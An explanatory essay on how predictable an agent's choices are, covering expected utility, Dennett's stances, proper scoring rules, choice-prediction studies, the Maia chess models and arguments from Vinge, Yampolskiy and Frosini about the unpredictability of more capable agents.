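# How predictable are the choices of an intelligent agent whose mechanisms are known?

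## What it means to predict an agent's choice

An agent is a system that selects among options according to its goals and beliefs. People are agents, and decision theorists and philosophers commonly use the word for firms, animals and chess programs too. Predicting an agent's choice means saying in advance what it will do, based on something known about the agent or its situation. Such predictions can fail for quite different reasons.

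A chess novice who knows the rules is watching a world champion play. The novice could write down every legal move in the position, perhaps twenty of them. The champion's next move would be on that list, but the novice has no idea which one it is.

Someone in the tenth century would not have predicted that people a thousand years later would cool their houses with air conditioners. They would have understood the problem and might have suggested sensible solutions, such as building in the hills or channelling a stream under the floor. But an air conditioner depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody knew about then, and on an electric motor to exploit it.

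The chess novice knows the legal moves but not which one will be chosen. The person in the tenth century doesn't know a mechanism, meaning a causal route by which an action produces its effect, such as a legal chess move or the cooling cycle of an air conditioner. The novice could improve by getting better at judging known options, whereas the person in the tenth century needs to learn some physics. The two kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse because both lead to surprise.

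### Two readings of "known mechanisms"

Knowing an agent's mechanisms could mean knowing all the causal routes open to it, such as the legal moves in a game or the ways of cooling a house. It could also mean knowing the internal workings that produce its choice, such as a program, brain processes or a neural network's learnt numerical weights.

A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. Someone playing against a chess machine knows all the routes but usually knows nothing about the program. An engineer might have the complete source code of a system that designs cooling equipment and know no thermodynamics.

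A predictor who knows the routes still has to work out which of them serves the agent best. This requires knowing the agent's goals and information, and often having about as much skill as the agent. A predictor who knows the internal workings could in principle trace the computation instead, but this may take as much work as the agent's own thinking. If the agent hears the prediction, the predictor also has to trace how hearing it affects the computation.

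### Expected utility

To get from a list of options to a prediction, the predictor needs some account of how agents pick. The usual one is expected utility theory. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities (numerical values) of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

Here $O$ is the set of outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs act $A$, and $U(o)$ is the value of $o$ to the agent. An agent that follows the theory performs the act with the highest total.

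The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to the walker, staying dry with free hands is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a predictor with these numbers predicts that the walker will take the umbrella.

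The predictor needs to know the walker's utilities, not just the order of the walker's preferences. A second walker ranks the outcomes in the same order and faces the same 0.6 chance of rain, but has utilities of 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 2 for wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so this walker leaves the umbrella, while the first takes it. The predictor also needs to use the walker's own probabilities. If the first walker has misread the forecast and thinks the chance of rain is 0.3, that walker values leaving the umbrella at 7, and a predictor who uses the true forecast will get the choice wrong.

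This theory is mainly an account of how people should decide. Economists have also used it to predict what people do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it gets many real-life decisions wrong. Even as an ideal, it has competitors. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), another entry in the encyclopedia, describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. So the formula is probably best treated as a benchmark that predicts an agent's choices well to the extent that the agent comes close to maximising.

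### Three ways to predict the same chess computer

Expected utility theory predicts an agent's choices from its goals and beliefs and ignores what is inside it. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) compared this way of predicting with two others, calling each a "stance" that an opponent could take to anticipate the moves of a chess-playing computer.

A predictor who takes the physical stance starts from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, and follows the electrical inputs through the circuits to the reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle, because he expected quantum indeterminacies to cancel out in a digital machine unless somebody had built in a randomiser. In practice there would be too many variables to calculate, and people mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they see that a computer is unplugged and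 predict that it won't reply.

Predicting a computer's behavior from the design stance requires knowing its program but not its physics. The predictor traces the program's instructions, at whatever level of detail is convenient, and assumes that each part works as designed. The predictions are correct as long as nothing breaks.

A predictor who takes the intentional stance works out the most rational move, given the computer's goals, the rules of the game and the information the computer has, and predicts that the computer will make it. The predictor doesn't need to know the computer's circuits or code, but must assume that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. The relevant information can include facts about the opponent. In Dennett's example, the computer's best move may depend on whether it has information about his inability to see four moves ahead, or about his weakness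 for exchanging knights and bishops.

Predicting an agent from the physical or design stance requires knowledge of its internal workings, while the intentional stance uses its goals, its beliefs and the ways it can bring about outcomes. Dennett reported that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers, who had the program, to predict from the design stance. A person hoping to beat such a machine did better by treating it as a rational opponent.

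Dennett acknowledged that these predictions are precarious. The predictor may be unable to tell what goals and information the computer has. The goals and information may not single out one best move. Or the predictor may be worse than the computer at finding the best move, as the novice is compared with the champion. None of these failures involves a mechanism unknown to the predictor. The stance also fails where the design is flawed, because the predictor assumes a good design and so has no warning of lapses.

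### Four targets of prediction

A person watching the champion could try to name the exact move, give a probability for each possible move, say what the outcome will be, or say what general kind of move is coming. So far, "predicting the choice" has meant only the first of these. Someone can be hopeless at one kind of prediction and good at another.

Researchers who model human chess players usually score exact predictions by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which the model's top-ranked move is the one the human played. *Chessformer* (2026) uses this measure for Maia-3, a model that receives the position and both players' ratings. The test excludes the first ten moves of each game, which a model can easily memorise, and everything after a player first has less than thirty seconds left, when play becomes noisier. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) adds a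 looser test, in which the model succeeds if the human's move is among its top three.

The rules of chess fix what counts as one move, but in most other settings what counts as the exact act depends on how it is described. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, imagined Martians who could predict, from physics alone, every finger movement of a stockbroker telephoning an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Indefinitely many other finger movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. For nearly everyone's purposes the order is the act, so it is enough to predict the order without predicting the finger movements.

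Predicting a probability for each possible act is less ambitious than predicting the exact act, but more informative when several acts are plausible. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan builds models of this kind for chess. The model described in *Time and Difficulty* (Regan 2024) assigns every legal move a probability that depends on the value strong chess programs give the move. It relates value to probability by assuming bounded rationality, meaning that players' ability to find good moves is limited. The model thus keeps the utilities of the standard theory but drops the assumption that the agent always takes the best option.

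Outcome prediction means predicting the result an agent will bring about, whichever option it takes. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay from Read the Sequences, gives the example of an observer too weak at chess to guess different moves for Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster in the same position. Believing that Kasparov is the better player raises the observer's estimate of his chance of winning, even though it doesn't change the guesses about his moves. Being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure of the result is called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

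Finally, a predictor can forecast the general kind of act. In *True Believers*, Dennett concedes that nobody can foresee the exact trades of a stock trader or the exact words of a politician's speech. But people can still be very confident that a particular trader will not buy utilities today, or that a particular politician will side with the unions against the party. Dennett makes a similar point about chess, where a typical position has many legal moves but only about half a dozen worth considering. An observer who can identify those half-dozen has narrowed the possibilities considerably, even without knowing which one the player will choose.

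### Calibration and the logarithmic score

If a predictor gives an act a probability of 15%, the forecast is not simply right or wrong, so it needs a different kind of test. One natural requirement is that the predictor be calibrated, meaning that events they give a probability of x% happen x% of the time.

The novice can meet this requirement immediately. With twenty legal moves on the list, the novice gives each of them 5%. The champion then plays exactly one of the twenty. So of the events that the novice rated at 5%, one in twenty happens, which is 5%, and the same will hold in every other position with twenty legal moves. The calibration is perfect, and it took no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. (It does depend on counting all moves together. If a critic counted only the moves that give away the queen for nothing, the champion would play them far less than 5% of the time, and the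 novice would fail that narrower test.)

Predictions from the intentional stance can be empty in much the same way. Dennett gives the example of ascribing to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. From these, one can correctly predict that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already.

What the novice's forecast lacks is concentration, and the logarithmic score is a standard way to take this into account. If the forecaster gave probability $p(y)$ to the event $y$ that actually happened, the penalty is

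$$S = -\log p(y)$$

so a low probability for the actual event costs a great deal and a probability near 1 costs almost nothing. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Good's work of 1952 for the result that this score is strictly proper. That means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probabilities they really believe, and in no other way. For an event with two possible results the proof is short. A forecaster who believes $q$ and states $p$ expects a penalty of $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $q/p=(1-q)/(1-p)$, which holds only when $p=q$. Exaggerating one's confidence therefore does not pay on average, and neither does hedging.

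With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is in bits. The novice's penalty is $\log_2 20$, or about 4.32 bits, on every move. Suppose a stronger observer picks out six serious candidates, gives each 15% and spreads the remaining 10% over the other fourteen moves. A third observer puts 80% on a single move and spreads 20% over the other nineteen. The table gives the average penalties, including the third observer's penalty if that 80% is overconfident.

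| Forecast over 20 legal moves | How often the champion plays a given top-rated move | Calibrated? | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every move | 5% | yes | 4.32 bits |
| 15% on each of six moves | 15% | yes | 3.18 bits |
| 80% on one move | 80% | yes | 1.57 bits |
| 80% on one move, overconfident | 30% | no | 4.70 bits |

The overconfident observer names the exact move six times as often as the novice could by guessing, but still gets a worse score, and would have to be right about 36% of the time to match the novice. A forecaster can therefore be more accurate on the exact act and still assign worse probabilities, and work on human players shows some sign that accuracy and the quality of the probabilities differ. *Maia-2* (2024), a report on an earlier model in the same series as Maia-3, notes that the model was almost two percentage points more accurate than any other model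 tested, but that accuracy figures may hide larger improvements in prediction. It therefore also reports perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average penalty in bits. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely moves that would leave the forecaster equally unsure, which is 20 for the novice and about 9 for the observer with six candidates. On that measure Maia-2 was substantially better than its predecessor at every skill level.

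The penalty on a single move is called surprisal, and it can help show where in a game moves are hard to predict. The models in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* became less certain in the middle game, perhaps because players typically have more viable moves at that stage.

The Brier score is also proper. For an event that either happens or does not, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 or 0). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice between scores has to depend on which errors matter. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when an event that the forecaster rated as impossible happens, because the Brier penalty is then 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite. The novice can't receive an infinite penalty, because the rules of chess determine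 which moves are possible and the novice gives each of them 5%. There is no complete list of ways to cool a house, so a forecaster who doesn't know about air conditioners and spreads all the probability over the ways they know gives the air conditioner a probability of zero.

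## How context settles a choice among known options

Someone who knows all of an agent's options still needs to know its situation to predict its choice, because a small change in the situation can make the best option second best.

Suppose an agent chooses between option A, which pays 10 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, and option B, which pays 6 for certain. The agent knows $p$ and wants the highest average payoff. A pays $10p$ on average, so the agent takes A when $p$ is above 0.6 and B when $p$ is below 0.6. The predictor knows both options, the agent's goal and its decision rule.

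If the predictor knows only that $p$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, with every value equally likely, they can predict the choice with at most 50% accuracy, because half the range lies on each side of 0.6. If they know instead that $p$ lies between 0.8 and 0.9, they can be certain that the agent will take A without knowing $p$ exactly, because every value in that range leads to the same choice.

### The margin and the predictor's error

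The second prediction is easier because the predictor's error is small compared with the margin, which is the difference in value, for the agent, between its best option and its second best. If the predictor puts $p$ at 0.85, give or take 0.05, then A is worth about 8.5 and leads B by 2.5. The estimate of A's value could be wrong by at most 0.5, which is too little to change the order. A narrower range doesn't always make prediction easier. A predictor who knows that $p$ lies between 0.59 and 0.61 has a range five times narrower, but is back to 50%, because the estimated margin at 0.6 is zero and any error could matter.

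In between, the chance of a correct prediction rises steadily. Let $m$ be the estimated margin and $e$ the largest possible error in it, with all errors up to $e$ in either direction equally likely. When $m$ is smaller than $e$, the predictor is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{m}{e}\right)$$

and when $m$ is larger than $e$ the predictor is always right. For example, if $p$ lies between 0.55 and 0.70, the middle of the range is 0.625, so $m$ is 0.25 and $e$ is 0.75. The formula gives two thirds, which is also the share of the range that lies above 0.6.

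The error can occur even when no facts are missing. The chess novice can see the whole board but still misjudges what each move is worth, which has the same effect as not knowing $p$.

The choices that are hardest to predict are often the ones that matter least to the agent, because the margin between the options is small. At $p = 0.61$, for example, A is better than B by only 0.1. These choices can still matter a lot to other people. A driver may be almost indifferent between two roads home, but someone who owns a shop on one of them cares which road the driver takes.

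### Softmax choice

The agent in this example never makes a mistake, but people do. A common way to allow for this is the softmax rule, known in game theory as (logit) quantal response, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

Here $U(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the agent, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent takes the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the agent comes closer to always picking the best option.

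If $p$ is 0.65, A is worth 6.5 and B is worth 6.0. At $\beta = 1$ the odds in favour of A are $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65 to 1, so the agent takes A 62% of the time. At $\beta = 10$ the odds are $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, and the agent takes A 99% of the time.

With two options, the logarithm of the odds is $\beta$ times the margin. A margin of 5 at $\beta = 1$ gives the same 99% chance of choosing the favored option as a margin of 0.5 at $\beta = 10$. So an erratic agent can be as predictable as a careful one if its choices have large enough margins.

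The rule can also describe a perfectly consistent agent when the predictor can't see everything that affects the values. If the unseen parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the predictor's probabilities take exactly the softmax form. The predictor can't tell from a single choice which interpretation is right. Offering the same agent the same choice repeatedly can help, because a consistent agent will keep picking the same option if its circumstances haven't changed.

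### Ties, incomplete preferences and menus

If $p$ is exactly 0.6, both options are worth 6 and expected utility theory permits either. The predictor could know the agent's goals, beliefs and options perfectly and still have to guess. Knowing the agent's internal workings might help. For example, a program might always take the first option on its list when two are tied, even though this rule is not part of its goals.

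Incomplete preferences are different from ties. Any improvement breaks a tie, so raising B's payoff to 6.01 is enough to make an agent with a tie take B. But someone who can't decide between a job abroad and staying near their elderly parents probably won't be swayed by an extra £100 a year for the job. This person has no ranking of the two options for the predictor to discover. The predictor can still rule out some choices, since the person won't accept the job at the old salary when the same job is available at the higher one.

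In other cases the agent's ranking of two options depends on what else is available. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. With two apples left, the guest would have taken one. This reversal violates the usual conditions for consistent choice, under which adding an option can't change the order of the others. Softmax with fixed utilities can't produce it either, because the relative odds of two options depend only on their own utilities.

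The guest's behaviour is sensible. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. One reply is that the options need better descriptions. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and the inconsistency disappears once they are described differently.

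These positions have much the same implication for a predictor. The list "take the apple, take nothing" contains everything the guest can physically do, but it omits the number of apples, which decides the choice. The predictor has to know about the norm to realise that this number is worth recording.

### How much of a choice is predictable at all

A predictor who is often wrong might have a poor theory, or might have a good theory and too little information about the context. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a way to separate the two. They compare a model's error with the error of a naive guess and with the lowest error that anyone could achieve from the same information:

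$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

*Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a model's completeness as the fraction of the predictable variation that it captures.

To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers build a lookup table. It records the average or most common response to each problem in one part of the data, and they use it to predict the responses in the rest. With enough responses to each problem, no other rule based on the same description of the problem can do much better. Any remaining error comes from things the description leaves out, such as differences between people.

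The table gives the main results of the 2019 paper. For lotteries and coin flips, the error is the average squared difference between prediction and response. For games, it is the share of wrong predictions.

| Task | Model | Naive error | Model's error | Lowest achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | Expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Valuing lotteries | Cumulative prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
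| Games with no dominated action | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games with one clearly better action | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitating coin flips | Best published model | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The lottery data came from 179 students in Zurich, who stated the lowest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. Expected utility theory predicted their answers barely better than the naive guess, which was the lottery's average payoff. Cumulative prospect theory, which treats gains and losses differently and allows for people overweighting some probabilities, did far better.

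Even so, prospect theory's predictions were typically off by about 8 units of money (the square root of 67.38). Different people value the same lottery differently, and no theory can predict those differences from the prizes and probabilities alone. More information about the people helps. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, and the lowest achievable squared error on the other lotteries was 55.45.

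In the games, two people who couldn't communicate each picked one of three actions at the same time. The data covered 23,137 choices in 486 games, and the players got no feedback between games. The next table shows one player's payoffs in one game. The other player's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 40 | 10 | 70 |
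| **Play 2** | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| **Play 3** | 30 | 100 | 60 |

Someone who expects the other player to choose at random should play action 3, which yields 63 on average, compared with 40 for action 1 and 33 for action 2. Someone who expects the other player to reason this way and play 3 should play 1 and get 70. Action 2 may appeal to someone who hopes both players will aim for the largest total, since each gets 80 if both play it. Because a player could have a reason for any of the three actions, a predictor who knows every payoff still has to know what the player believes about the other. In the part of the data that contains this game, the lookup table was wrong 34% of the time.

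The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best response to random play, and more sophisticated players respond to a mixture of the less sophisticated ones. In every game in the data, the model's top prediction was the best response to random play. The model did well when that action beat the next best by a large margin, at least a quarter of the largest payoff. In those games it was wrong 28% of the time, and the lookup table 27%. In games with no dominated action (one that is worse than some other action whatever the other player does), the lookup table was wrong 41% of the time. A large margin therefore made people easier to predict, even with the best possible theory.

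When people imitate coin flips, the options are closer to a tie, because neither heads nor tails is a better answer. Participants tried to produce random-looking sequences of eight flips, and Fudenberg and colleagues predicted the eighth from the first seven. The lowest achievable error was only slightly below the 0.25 that comes from always predicting a 50% chance of heads. But people have habits, such as avoiding long runs. The published theories captured at most 14% of what was predictable, while a lookup table that used only the number of heads so far captured 59%.

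A theory can score high on completeness because it is flexible enough to fit many patterns of behaviour. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledged that cumulative prospect theory, which has four adjustable parameters in this test, might score well for this reason. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore also measure restrictiveness, which is a model's average error on made-up data sets. A model that fits real data well but made-up data badly has captured something specific to people.

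The original measure scores the best-fitting version of a theory. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) introduces "probabilistic completeness", which scores a theory together with a probability distribution over its parameters, so a theory scores lower if many of its possible parameter settings fit badly. This seems closer to the position of someone who has to predict choices before seeing any.

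### Larger experiments

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. This was more than thirty times as many as in the largest previous data set. They then trained neural networks constrained to the structure of a particular theory. For expected utility, a network learnt the utility function that fitted best, and a softmax rule turned the resulting values into choice probabilities.

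Expected utility correctly predicted which gamble most participants chose in 81.4% of the problems. A version of prospect theory was right in 82.3%, and an unrestricted network, which could use all the information about both gambles, was right in 84.8%.

The 81.4% is a plain success rate, so it isn't directly comparable to the 11% for expected utility in the lottery study, which is an improvement over an already sensible guess. Predicting which gamble someone prefers is also easier than predicting an exact price, because even a crude theory will be right whenever one gamble is much more attractive than the other.

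The unrestricted network's advantage came largely from something like Sen's menu dependence. Expected utility theory and prospect theory value each gamble independently of the other, then compare the two values. Peterson and colleagues found that predictions improved markedly when a payoff's value could depend on the other gamble's payoffs. So for these participants, a complete description of one gamble wasn't enough to determine how attractive it was.

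A simpler model, which switches between two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities depending on the problem, reached 84.2%. If every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, the model skipped the calculation and used a fixed probability that people would choose the worse gamble.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, ran a similar study of games, using more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games. A neural network again predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories. But in the study of gambles, researchers' theories tended to do better than the networks when there was only as much data as in earlier experiments.

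In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to predict many kinds of choice with one model. They further trained a large language model on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which over 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

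Critics have mostly objected to the claim that Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur doesn't explain the processes that produce people's choices. It adds that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not they came from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs can't show that a system works the way people do, since a system with no cognition could produce the same outputs.

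These objections don't make Centaur's predictions any less accurate. If anything, they suggest that a predictor can do well without knowing the agent's internal workings or assuming that the agent is rational, a possibility Dennett's three stances don't cover. But they do affect how far to trust the predictions in unfamiliar kinds of situations. A record of past successes gives less reason to expect the predictions to hold there than a good account of the processes behind people's choices would, especially if the new situation is unlike anything in Psych-101.

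### Predicting human chess moves

In chess, the full list of options is known in every position, and millions of recorded games show what people chose. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested whether the strongest programs, which evaluate moves most accurately, are also the best at predicting these choices. It used roughly 500,000 positions for each of nine rating groups of players on the website Lichess.

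Stockfish, a program that searches through possible continuations, matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Leela, which learnt by playing against itself, matched 46% at best. Both programs play far better than the people they were predicting.

Restricting how far ahead Stockfish could look did not make it better at predicting weak players' moves. Of the versions tested, the one that looked furthest ahead predicted best, even for relatively weak players. A weakened program may lose as often as a human beginner, but it makes different mistakes in different positions.

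Their own models, Maia, use a neural network based on Leela's. They trained a separate model for each rating group, on 12 million games each, to predict human moves rather than find the best ones. The models correctly predicted up to 52.9% of moves, and each was most accurate for players rated close to those in its training games. Looking ahead through possible continuations makes a program play better, but it made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Giving the models the preceding moves improved accuracy by about 3 points.

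Maia's results also support the margin argument. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish to estimate how much more likely the player was to win after the best move in each position than after the second best. Maia and Leela were both more accurate when this difference was larger. In many positions with only one good move, that move is obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

Later models use more of the context. Maia-2 takes both players' ratings into account. *Maia-2* reports that, with the position unchanged, changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of cases, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%. *Chessformer* reports that Maia-3, the most accurate model in the series, matched 57.1% of moves on a common set of 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Maia-3 receives the seven previous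 positions as well as the current one, which may explain part of the improvement, although its design also differs in other ways.

Better players are generally easier for these models to predict. In the tests in *Matilda* (2026), Maia-3's accuracy rose from 52.1% for players rated 900 to 1200 to 61.2% for those rated 2500 to 2800, then fell to 58.0% for players above 2800. Strong players find the best move more often, so that move is a safer guess. *Maia-2* attributes the remaining difficulty of predicting the very best players to the complexity and depth of their moves.

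Nobody knows how much higher the accuracy could go. *Maia-2* puts the ceiling far below 100%, because the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. A lookup table can't measure the ceiling for most positions after the opening, because too few people have faced each one.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, tested whether context beyond the board position, namely the clock, which earlier Maia models ignored, helps predict a player's moves. They trained two otherwise nearly identical models and gave only one of them information about the clock and the pace of recent moves. Over about 1.5 million positions, this model correctly predicted 56.2% of moves, compared with 55.5% for the other. When the player had less than 5% of their starting time left, the advantage grew from 0.7 to about 2.5 percentage points.

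The difference is clearer in the mistakes. In positions where players were this short of time, the humans made serious blunders on 11.6% of moves. The model with access to the clock blundered on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. Dziwniel and Lu then gave the first model the same positions, falsifying only the clock and the recent pace of play so that the player seemed to have plenty of time. Its blunder rate dropped to 9.0%. This experiment tested a model rather than people, but the model had learnt its behaviour from human games.

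## Predicting the result without predicting the move

The Maia models predict people's moves by learning from records of human games. A predictor without such records has to work out the agent's best move, which is hard if the agent is the better player. Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, quotes his account of trying to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told Vinge that he couldn't write it and neither could anyone else.

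Vinge concluded that the world would pass beyond our understanding once intelligences greater than our own existed. Arbital makes the narrower claim that we can't predict exactly what such intelligences will do, though we can still know something about them.

### Vinge's principle

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The argument has two premises:

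1. Someone who could predict every move of a better player could play as well as that player, by making the predicted moves.
2. The predictor can't play that well.
3. Therefore, the predictor can't predict every move.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but someone who can't predict every move may still be able to predict nearly all of them. If the champion is in check and has only one legal reply, even the novice can predict it with certainty.

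A few misses can also account for a large difference in strength. Suppose someone has a 95% chance of predicting each of the champion's moves, independently of the others. Over a game of forty moves, this person will miss two on average and has only a 13% chance of missing none. If one of the missed moves was the only way to avoid losing a piece, the 38 correct predictions won't help much.

Even very strong players can fail to find a better player's move. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a puzzle in which AlphaZero, a chess program that learnt by playing against itself, moved a bishop to f5 to control the square e4. A grandmaster moved the same bishop to h5 after considering two other moves. The grandmaster knew that the bishop could go to f5, so the difficulty was in judging how good that move was.

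The grandmaster's score on this type of puzzle improved by two out of four between the first and third phases of the study. This is very little data, but it suggests that people can learn some of what makes a stronger player's moves good. A predictor who learns enough may eventually play as well as the agent, and the argument would then no longer apply.

### Testing the premises

A predictor can easily play tic-tac-toe as well as any opponent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, provided the player can't act on anything outside the game. The argument's premise that the agent plays better than the predictor is therefore false here, so the argument gives no reason to expect unpredictable moves.

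Someone who plays as well as another player may still be unable to predict that player's moves. In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides play correctly, so a perfect player can't tell where another perfect player will start. However, anyone who can predict all of a player's moves can play as well as that player.

A predictor might also run a copy of the agent's program. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, could run it under the same conditions and predict its moves without being good at chess. But this person could also play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves the copy produced. So it's still true that anyone who can predict the agent's moves can play as well as the agent, but it's wrong to assume that the predictor can't play that well. Arbital allows for this case by restricting the claim to prediction "without machine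 aid".

A reader's comment under the same article objects that a person could do Deep Blue's calculations by hand. Suppose a machine does a million steps a second and takes three minutes over a move. A person doing one step a second would need almost six years to predict that move. With unlimited time, this person could predict every move and also play every move. Whether they would then be as good at chess as the machine depends, as the reader says, on whether skill includes speed. In a timed game it does, so the principle is safest when it is about people who have to think unaided in the time available. (For some programs, no general method can work out the answer even with unlimited time.)

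The premise that a predictor could copy the moves does not always hold. In chess, anyone who knows the right move can make it, but a tennis fan may correctly predict that a champion will serve down the middle without being able to hit that serve. The argument works best for acts that are hard to choose but easy to carry out.

The predictions also have to cover any situation the predictor might face. Someone who has memorised a championship game can predict every move in a replay of it. But if they copied those moves in their own game, they wouldn't know what to play once the opponent did something different.

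An agent can be unpredictable without being more capable than its observer. Arbital describes an AI system that is less competent than a human but searches a part of the strategy space that humans find difficult to handle. It suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. In chess, Stockfish and Leela often fail to predict human moves, even though they play far better than people. So an observer's failure to predict an agent is not, by itself, good evidence that the agent is smarter.

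### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents a similar argument as a formal proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But by definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

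Someone who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence is plausibly just as smart only if they get every decision right. Correctly predicting that a superintelligence will move its king out of check doesn't make someone superintelligent. The proof therefore rules out predicting all of the decisions, but not predicting most of them.

The step also has a problem when people use tools. A person who runs a copy of the system can make the same decisions as the system. If the copy counts towards the person's intelligence, the person is as smart as the system, so the system isn't smarter than every person. If the copy doesn't count, a person can make the same decisions as the system without being as smart as it, and the step fails. Restricting the proof to unaided people avoids this problem, but then the proof establishes little more than Vinge's principle.

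Yampolskiy acknowledges that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The proof doesn't support this rule, because it doesn't establish how often a predictor will be wrong. The chess results also suggest that predictability depends on more than skill, since Maia-3 was least accurate on the weakest players.

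Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI impossible forever. This assumes that nobody can be certain a system is safe without knowing exactly what it will do. But some other properties of a system can be guaranteed without that knowledge. If a chess program only ever chooses from a correct list of legal moves, its designer can be certain that it will never make an illegal move, without knowing which moves it will make. Safety may be much harder to guarantee in this way, especially for a system that acts in the real world, but the proof doesn't show that it is impossible.

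His own review of the literature includes a contrary result. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied processes that nobody can predict in full detail without simulating every step, and found that some of them are predictable at a coarser level of description.

### Frosini's pigeonhole argument

Frosini (2008), in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, also concludes that any sufficiently intelligent entity is unpredictable, but his argument relies on the observer being able to distinguish only a limited number of states. It doesn't assume that the entity is smarter than the observer.

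Frosini defines an entity's intelligence as the number of time steps it survives. He calls an entity contradictory if it does different things at two moments when the observer sees the same state of the entity and the same state of its environment. He also assumes that the environment is deterministic from the observer's point of view, so the same pair of states always leads to the same next state of the environment.

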